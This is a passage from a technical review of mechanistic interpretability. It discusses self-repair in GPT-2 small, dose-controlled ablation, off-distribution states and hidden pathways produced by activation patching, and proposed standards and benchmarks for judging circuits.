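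*Copy Suppression*, first released by McDougall and colleagues in 2023, offers a less dramatic explanation of compensation, based on a head that works against the answer. This head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, is one of the two negative name movers, and it lowers the score of whatever token the network is about to predict. If an experimenter removes the name movers, the network predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. Part of the lost score comes back, although no component has taken over the name movers' function. This may be some of the compensation that Gong and colleagues measured outside the eight known backups, because the heads they counted there include both negative name movers.

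Rushing and Nanda made the most systematic study in *Explorations of self-repair in language models* (2024). They found that the amount of self-repair varied from input to input, and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They identified two causes. One was a small number of late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head's effect, and do so less when the head is removed. The other was normalisation, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before calculating the logits. Removing a large contribution can reduce that size, which scales up the remaining contributions. If the size falls by a tenth, every remaining contribution grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, even if no other component changes its output.

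### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, but that a deletion experiment cannot reveal it because it gives only one measurement to compare with the intact network. A component that switches on when another fails could produce the same result as one that responds in proportion to the other's output. The researchers therefore vary the degree of damage.

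Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted, so one of the two is true and the other false. Let *a* be a component's activation on the current statement, *a*′ its activation on the partner, and *m* the average of the two. If an experimenter overwrites the activation with a value *v*, the dose is

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*).

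At a dose of +1, the component has its normal value. At −1, it has its partner's value, as in activation patching. At 0, it is halfway between the two and carries no signal about which statement is true.

An ordinary ablation changes a component's activation by an amount the experimenter does not choose. Suppose a neuron has these activations on two pairs of statements, and its average over all four is 4.25.

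| Pair | Activation, true statement | Activation, false statement | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −2 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −9 | −0.50 |

The doses are for the true statement in each pair. The signs are reversed for the false one, so zero ablation reverses the neuron's signal on true statements and exaggerates it on false ones. Mean ablation comes much closer to removing the signal, but its dose still differs from pair to pair. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses from mean ablation for two of the name movers in GPT-2 small. The typical dose was close to zero for both, but for one, 40 per cent of the sentence pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to +1. Some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair may come from this variation.

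### The law and its evidence

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons in each. Swapping the core's activation for its partner's value removed 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict.

They then held the core at a series of doses and measured how much each later component contributed. To do this they replaced the later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core was held at the corresponding dose. The contribution *E* is the amount of the verdict's logit difference that this replacement removes. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they report, *E* follows a straight line:

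*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is the component's coupling to the core, and the intercept, "own", is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal fades. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of the Qwen model is a strong counterweight. On true statements its intercept is −1.78 and its slope −1.16.

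| Dose to the core | Measured contribution | Contribution from the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2.86 | −2.94 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| −3 | +2.93 | +1.71 |
| −5 | +3.95 | +4.03 |
| −7 | +4.08 | +6.36 |

In the intact model, this neuron pushes strongly towards the wrong verdict. The push weakens as the core's signal fades, and at extreme doses the neuron supports the right verdict. The line fits the response well within the natural range but poorly outside it, where the response first steepens and then levels off.

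Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions don't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in advance for having output weights that raise or lower words such as "true" and "wrong".

The coupling appears to exist before anyone intervenes. The same components responded in the same direction in the base versions of the models, which had not been through instruction training. The coupling was also stronger when the direction the core writes to more closely matched the directions the later component reads from, a match that depends only on the weights (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). But this match does not show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and a dormant backup would also need a connection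 to the core to respond to the core's failure.

Normalisation could account for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three components that Ahmad and colleagues checked. It also multiplies a contribution by a positive number, which cannot turn opposition into support. But they swapped activations rather than deleting them, and a swap need not shrink the residual stream, so the result leaves open how much normalisation matters in ordinary ablation.

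### How straight is the line?

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. A simple calculation shows that this is not strong evidence against a switch. It uses a hypothetical component that contributes nothing until the core has lost its whole signal, and only then begins to respond.

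| Dose to the core | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Line fitted to +1, 0 and −1 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

At both held-out doses the line misses by 0.08, or 8 per cent of the range. Predictions as good as the paper's are therefore possible even for a component that switches on. When the doses lie symmetrically around zero, a curved term of any size can hardly affect the slope, so the paper's finding that adding one barely changed the slopes is not very reassuring either.

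Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the first problem in an appendix, where they show that a quadratic curve predicts the held-out doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. They conclude that the response is smooth and roughly linear, but do not rule out other smooth shapes.

The evidence from GPT-2 small is better. The core was two of the three name movers, and the later heads came from the published circuit and the literature on copy suppression. Seven of the ten heads that the core could influence met the criteria for the law, and a straight line explained a median of 97 per cent of the variation in their responses. The imagined switch would have a curved term 0.86 to 1 times the size of its linear term, depending on the number of doses fitted. The ratio was at most 0.57 for nine of the ten heads.

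All seven were counterweights. The copy suppression head had a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of the other six ranged from −0.13 to −0.02. Five of these six were backup name movers, and two further backups did not respond measurably. The last of the ten, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. The curve straightened when Ahmad and colleagues also held the copy suppression head at its swapped value, which suggests that the other negative name mover responds to the core largely through the copy suppression head.

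### Dormant backup or standing opposition?

On the older account, a backup does little until the name movers fail, and then takes over. On the new account, a component that always counteracted the name movers has less to counteract once they fail, and nothing takes over their role.

The difference matters for claims of necessity. Suppose removing the name movers lowers the logit difference only slightly. If another component normally counteracts their effect, the small drop accurately measures what they add to the intact network, and nothing has been repaired. If a dormant head has taken over, the drop is small because the network now uses a route that it did not use when intact.

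A straight line with a negative slope fits both accounts, so it cannot distinguish them. In Gong and colleagues' formula for a hidden backup, *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*, if *q* falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the name movers lose their signal, the backup contributes *b* − *bq*. This is Ahmad and colleagues' law with intercept *b* and slope −*b*. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact network can therefore still be a perfect counterweight by their definition.

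The intercept is what distinguishes the possibilities. These three invented components all have a slope of −1.

| Component | Intercept | Contribution when the core is intact | Contribution when the core has no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing opponent | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Backup that already helps | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Removing the core's signal raises the contribution of each of the three components by exactly 1, so an experimenter who measured only that change could not tell them apart. Ablating each one in the intact network would distinguish them, because the behaviour should improve without the standing opponent, stay the same without the dormant backup, and get worse without the third component.

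The neuron in Qwen is clearly a standing opponent, as are the strongest counterweights in the other three models. The backup name movers look more like the third case. As a group they already help in the intact GPT-2 small, since removing them slightly lowers the model's preference for the right name. Their response therefore doesn't seem to be a release of opposition, even if they follow the same equation. Ahmad and colleagues have made a good case that much of self-repair needs no switch, but a weaker case that opposition explains all of it.

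They also say that their results do not exclude "genuine gating", in which a component has almost no coupling to the core in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation. The best place to look for it is close to the intact state, at doses such as +0.9 and +0.8. A component with a standing coupling should already respond there in proportion to the dose, while a gated one should not respond. The main experiments used no dose between +1 and +½.

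A second test would use the variation that Rushing and Nanda described as noise. If the law is right, the dose that the ablation delivers on each sentence should predict the repair on that sentence, at least within the natural range. Plotting repair against dose would show how much of the noise the dose explains, and a gated component would appear as a bend.

### Training after ablation

A network could also recover over a longer period if the experimenter permanently deleted a component and then continued training. This is closer to what happens in an injured animal, but training gives the network practice, and the finches recovered without practice.

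The animal experiments suggest a way to distinguish readjustment from relearning. One could train one copy of the damaged network on text that includes the task and another on text without it. Recovery in the second copy would resemble the return of the finches' song, since the remaining parts would have readjusted without relearning the task. If only the first copy recovered, that would point to relearning. In either case, a second ablation, like the knockdown of *bag2* in the *bag3* mutants, could show which components the recovered behaviour depends on.

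Such experiments would also be relevant to machine unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Models can often regain what unlearning was meant to remove. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that this happens partly because standing couplings survive the removal, but they have tested this idea only for self-repair.

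## Do ablation and patching put a network into states it never enters by itself?

Ablation and patching both often put a network into states it never enters by itself. If a head writes either +1 or −1 into the residual stream, depending on the sentence, mean ablation may replace its output with 0, a value it never writes on its own. Activation patching inserts a value that the head produced on a real input, but the rest of the stream comes from a different sentence, so the combination may still be one that no natural input produces. Later components may respond to such an off-distribution state in ways they never respond to ordinary text. A patch that changes "Mary" to "John" might therefore work through a route that GPT-2 small never uses when it chooses between the names, and the logit difference would look the same either way.

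Biologists face this problem with several methods and have controls for it. A gene active far above its normal level can produce so much protein that the protein binds to molecules it would otherwise hardly touch. Experimenters lower the dose towards the natural level and check that the effect persists. In optogenetics, a flash of light can make a whole group of neurons fire at once, although they normally fire at different times. Experimenters can record the natural activity first and imitate it, as they did when choosing a slow rhythm to bring back a memory in mice. To check for side effects of morpholinos, they inject the morpholinos into fish that already lack the target gene.

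### Why patching leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that off-distribution states are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that its natural states fill a circle of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, one input produces the state (*r*, 0) and another produces (0, *r*), both on the edge of the circle. Copying the first neuron's activation from one run into the other gives (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

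√(*r*² + *r*²) = √2 × *r*,

which is about 41 per cent beyond the edge.

Patching is certain to stay within the natural range only if every natural value of one neuron can occur with every natural value of the others. If the range is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, this is true only when it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. With any other convex shape, an experimenter who tries enough pairs of inputs will eventually leave the natural range, though many patches may stay inside it.

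Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods shift activations from natural ones in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and the experimenter puts this version back into the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace in which patching has the effect a hypothesis predicts. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Some of this divergence may have no consequences, so it doesn't invalidate the methods.

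### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. Suppose the next layer multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and an intervention adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Then

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*,

so the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have computed without *v*. A later layer might also respond only to whether a number is positive, in which case changing it from 1 to 3 has no effect, even if 3 never occurs alongside the other activations.

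Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a unit or route that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output during the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sums the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Two natural states belong to class A and two to class B. The experimenter tries to turn the B states into A states by adding the difference between the class averages.

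| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed. The patch on B2 works through unit 1, which is also active in A1, but the patch on B1 works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. An experimenter who saw only the totals would count both as evidence for the same mechanism.

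One proposed safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states before continuing the run. This eliminates the false success on B1 but also the success on B2, because both patched states move to the midpoint between A1 and A2, which has a total of zero. Keeping a patched state within the range of a class therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will assign it to that class.

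The effect of a hidden pathway can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network classifies the patched B1 state as A in most contexts, but a moderate signal from elsewhere in the network shifts it to a third class, C. The same signal would not shift any natural state to C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in several contexts as well as reporting how far it diverges from natural states.

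### A direction that only seems to carry information

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already found one way that patching can create a hidden pathway. They studied patches that replace only the part of an activation that lies along a single direction, similar to partially restoring an ablated head's output.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* from input to output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times unit 1, plus 2 times unit 2, plus 1 times unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but its output weight is 0. Unit 2 is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. Only unit 3 carries *x* to the output.

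Suppose the experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 would give the same output, but this patch did not change unit 3. Unit 1 differed between the two inputs, and the patch transferred part of that difference to unit 2, where it could affect the output.

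Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes whether the name to ignore came first or second in the sentence. They looked in one MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and in the residual stream just after that block. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

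| What the experimenters patched | In the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights cancel, and in the residual stream it is the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the patch's effect in the MLP block but little of it in the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP block even slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. The residual stream direction therefore appears to be genuine, while the MLP direction appears to create a route that the model does not normally use.

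This reading is also supported by a test in which the experimenters replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers. They still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the block had learned. They expect such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. GPT-2 small's MLP blocks offer many candidates, since each has 3,072 hidden neurons and the output weights cancel at least three quarters of the possible directions.

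### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may include such directions. They apply the test to unit 3 of the copying network to show that it can reject a genuine direction. After they remove the disconnected part of unit 3's direction, patching 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

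This result depends on the vector's length. What remains of unit 3's direction has a length of about 0.45, and the reply uses it without rescaling it. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can distinguish the two directions.

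The reply's objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. The patch in GPT-2's MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial if the model hardly preferred either answer at first. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7 per cent fall important because several components carry the position signal, and three with effects of this size would reliably change the answer.

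They also reported misleading directions for factual recall in a larger model, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only encode an instruction to give the other fact's answer. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates.

These objections make it less clear how common or large the problem is, but they do not support the claim that this MLP block normally passes on the position of the names. The block could do so only if it also contained a second signal that cancelled the first, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely. The disagreement may have narrowed since, because Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the original title.

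### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads the input *x* to a later MLP block and computes

max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

where *u* is a fixed direction. They set the threshold *b* above the highest value that *u* · *x* reached on any test prompt. The unit's output is therefore zero on all of those prompts, but an intervention that pushes *x* far enough along *u* switches it on.

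They could also switch off the planted units and repeat an intervention. If an intervention that had succeeded before no longer produced the intended answer, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. The experiments covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and DAS. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" takes "are") and choosing between "he" and "she".

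The planted pathways were of four kinds:

- Silent pathways consist of new units that affect the output directly.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

### Distance is a poor guide

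An obvious check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours. The AUC here is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success lies farther from natural activations than a genuine one, so chance is 0.5. It was 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and did not exceed 0.62 on either task.

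An AUC below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the other successes. This is plausible, because a small change in activations can be enough for a planted pathway to change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. When failed interventions were included, the same distances were better at identifying interventions that relied mainly on a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers usually base claims about a mechanism on successful interventions.

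Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, changed activations at the line break after a model's answer, which changed its stated confidence. They report that the altered activations stayed within the natural variation between prompts. The result above makes this common reassurance weaker, because staying within that variation does not rule out a hidden pathway. Shifts of similar size at the next token had no such effect, which is more informative because it makes general disruption an unlikely explanation.

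The software library *reward-lens* flags patched activations by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average relative to the natural spread in each direction. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10 per cent of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. But a patch that works through the model's own mechanism should also have a large effect. The default threshold of 2 also seems too low. For normally distributed activations, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so a typical natural activation with 64 dimensions has a distance of about 8. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

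### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at the layers after the intervention. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range for the answer that the intervention produced. The score is

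(logit difference − logit difference with clamping) / typical natural logit difference,

with negative scores set to zero. Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of its answer, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3. The score is 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied as much preference as the model normally has.

For silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, the test's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. This is expected, because these pathways work by pushing neurons outside their natural ranges. For silent pathways, clamping is almost the same as switching the planted units off. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the informative case.

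For in-range pathways, they also tried a variant that moves each layer's activity to the nearest point on a flat surface fitted through similar natural activity, then clamps it.

| Model | Pronouns, clamping | Pronouns, variant | Verbs, clamping | Verbs, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
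| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant helps considerably in the Pythia models, but on pronouns in Qwen neither version does better than chance. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway through attention heads. Individual results can also vary with the hardware. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping test's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

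### Searches that find a shortcut

Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially likely to find hidden pathways. When DAS trained on models with silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 17 to 76 per cent in the larger models.

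Liu and Chen also ran a search that excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the main directions in which natural activations vary. If those directions contain the whole genuine signal, any success must come from elsewhere, just as any effect of a morpholino in fish that lack its target must have another cause. The restricted search still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of pronoun examples with the same three kinds of pathway, and 76 to 100 per cent of these successes relied mainly on planted units.

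In GPT-2, nearly all of DAS's successes on pronouns relied on these pathways. Penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes on pronouns still relied on the planted units.

### Models without planted pathways

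Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, and added the task with Mary and John for every model except the smaller Pythia. They counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1. With ordinary patching and DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

The restricted search gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, when it excluded only the original DAS direction and one main direction of variation, it succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspect, so the genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen, 49 of the same search's 154 successes on the verb task were suspect (32 per cent), as were 10 of 71 on the pronoun task (14 per cent), but none of the 206 on the task with Mary and John were. All the suspect successes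 came from interventions at the last token that pushed normally active neurons outside their range.

These cases are unconfirmed because later components may compensate for the clamping, which would make the score an unreliable measure of what the answer depended on. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the score missed nearly all wrong-mechanism successes through in-range pathways. A score above 1 identified at most 2.6 per cent of these, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those through silent, hijacking and distributed pathways.

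### Which claims depend on the natural route?

Grant and colleagues stress that the same divergence can be harmful to one claim and harmless to another. If the claim is that adding a certain direction makes a model write "she", the route the effect takes doesn't matter. The same is true for claims of inducing sufficiency in general, although someone who wants to control a model should check that the intervention also works in the contexts where they will use it.

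Hidden pathways cast doubt on the further claim that the model uses this direction to predict a pronoun in ordinary text. That claim is weakest when the only evidence is a direction found by searching for an effect on the output, especially if the direction lies inside an MLP block. It is stronger when patching the whole component has a similar effect, or when the direction lies in the residual stream, because every earlier component's contribution at that token must pass through the stream and cannot bypass the patch.

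If ablation puts a network into a state it never enters by itself, the behaviour may fail because the replacement value feeds later layers false information (spoofing) rather than because information was lost. The experiment still shows that the behaviour fails under that particular ablation.

Avoiding unnatural states altogether would rule out some useful experiments. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two heads, where the output *a* of an earlier head affects the output *b* of a later one. If patching the earlier head makes *b* follow the line *b* = *ma* + *c*, and patching the later head leaves *a* at its original value *a*₀, then the product

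(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

is zero in every state that either patch produces. An explanation that includes this product makes the same predictions for single patches as one that omits it. To find out whether the two heads interact in this way, the experimenter has to change *a* and also set *b* to a value it would not have taken in response.

Kadu and colleagues did this for an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. They measured the name mover's effect as the change in logit difference between holding its output at the original value and replacing it. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head's output altered that effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. When they repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, the changes were similarly small in all eight sentence templates. So once the name mover's output is fixed, its effect on the answer hardly depends on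 the S-inhibition head. They regard the result as exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

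## Which standards have been proposed, and how do published circuits fare against them?

The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" meets some of the looser proposed standards and fails most of the stricter ones it has been tested against. The loosest require only that a circuit give the right output when the rest of the network is ablated. Others require a correct account of what each part computes, or require the circuit to reproduce the network's mistakes as well.

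### The first two standards

In 2022 Wang and colleagues judged their 26 heads by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The first two compare the circuit with the full network, intact and damaged. Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need. A circuit *C* is minimal if, for every component *v* in it, there is some set *K* of its other components for which

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

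is large, where *F* is the average logit difference.

The set *K* accounts for redundancy. If *K* were empty, a backup name mover would look superfluous, because removing it changes little while the name movers work. Choosing the name movers as *K* shows why the backups belong in the circuit.

The free choice of *K* also makes the criterion lenient. For each head, *K* can be any of about 34 million subsets of the other 25 heads, and a useless head may still change the score noticeably for one of them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that the original criteria have no reference distribution, so it is unclear how large a change must be to be meaningful.

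Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in the same year. The researcher has to state which heads are involved and what information each one passes on, then replace activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent under that hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads signal only whether the repeated name came first or second, their outputs can come from any sentence that repeats the name in the same place. The researcher makes all such substitutions at once and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

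This test is much more demanding than running the circuit by itself, but it favors vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no substitutions, so it passes automatically. Interpreting the result therefore requires considering how much the hypothesis rules out.

### Three strict tests and six circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests.

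- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should score higher than the full network about as often as it scores lower. They allowed anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full network's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out what a useless connection looks like, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

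Two of the six circuits tested were hard-coded into transformers with Tracr, and both met the ideal. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. In very small transformers, a circuit for induction passed the tests of independence and minimality, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none of the tests. One was the circuit for Mary and John, and the other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

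Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit, because the test uses only which score is higher, not the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every sentence would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Passing is also weak evidence, because each test assumes the circuit is ideal and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. With too little data, a poor circuit can pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

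Their comparisons with random circuits are more favourable to GPT-2's circuits. The circuit for Mary and John was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. They could remove about 20 per cent of its connections, and about 50 per cent of those in the circuit about years, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were therefore larger than necessary, which is a reason to trim them rather than discard them.

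Ablating either GPT-2 circuit with replacement values from corrupted prompts had a larger effect than ablating the whole model, which counts against using damage as a measure of circuit quality. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

An explanation can pass causal scrubbing despite getting the intermediate steps wrong, if those errors never reach the output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the steps directly. The researcher writes the explanation as a program with one step for each block of the network, and defines one translation from the network's activations to the program's symbols and another from symbols back to activations. The paper then sets out four axioms that the program and translations should satisfy.

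| Comparison | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the activations and compare them with the program's symbols | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the program's result into the network and compare the answers | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Suppose one step of the program computes "the repeated name is second". To test component equivalence, the experimenter reads that value from the S-inhibition heads' output and checks whether it agrees with the program. To test component replaceability, the experimenter writes a standard activation for "second" into the network and checks whether the answer stays the same. This second test is a rescue that uses a substitute built from the hypothesis.

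The tests in the right-hand column are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 20 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of a transformer that does modular addition had evidence resembling both tests in the left-hand column but none for those in the right-hand column.

To check the axioms, the experimenter only has to count the test inputs on which the two sides disagree and calculate a confidence interval. Writing the program takes more work. Palumbo and colleagues did it for the modular addition network and for a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so the program could try all 32 combinations of true and false. The existing account of the Mary and John task describes attention heads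 but omits the MLP blocks, so it is not yet a program of this kind.

Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions rather than a calculation. They separate causal relevance (does changing the component change the behaviour?), causal role (what operation does it perform?) and organisation (how do the roles depend on one another?). Ablating the S-inhibition heads tests only their relevance. To establish their role, a researcher would state the proposed operation and predict which later quantities should change and which should not. If these heads signal which name the name movers should ignore, changing their output should shift the name movers' attention but not affect the earlier duplicate token heads.

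Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of attention heads as a separate hypothesis. The heads that carry out a model's algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays much the same, so a list of heads can describe something less stable than the mechanism. Their scheme has no pass mark, so two researchers could apply it to the same circuit and disagree about whether its role is established.

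### A leaderboard for search methods

The circuit track of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), ranks methods for finding circuits and does not include individual published circuits. Each method produces circuits of several sizes for each model and task, and the benchmark measures their faithfulness on a scale where the fully ablated network scores 0 and the intact network scores 1.

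Two scores summarize how faithful a method's circuits are across different sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. A method whose circuits matched the network at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform the task well, and CMD for explaining what the model does, including undesirable behavior. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the best methods it reports had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for a random ordering.

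The leaderboard's main ranking uses CPR. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their method held first place with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking of components by training on circuits of randomly chosen sizes, so that each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, these circuits improve on the ablated network by more than five times as much as the intact network does. This is impressive as optimisation, but odd for circuits that are supposed to explain the intact network. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshooting at one circuit size can hide a shortfall at another, and that large circuits dominate the score.

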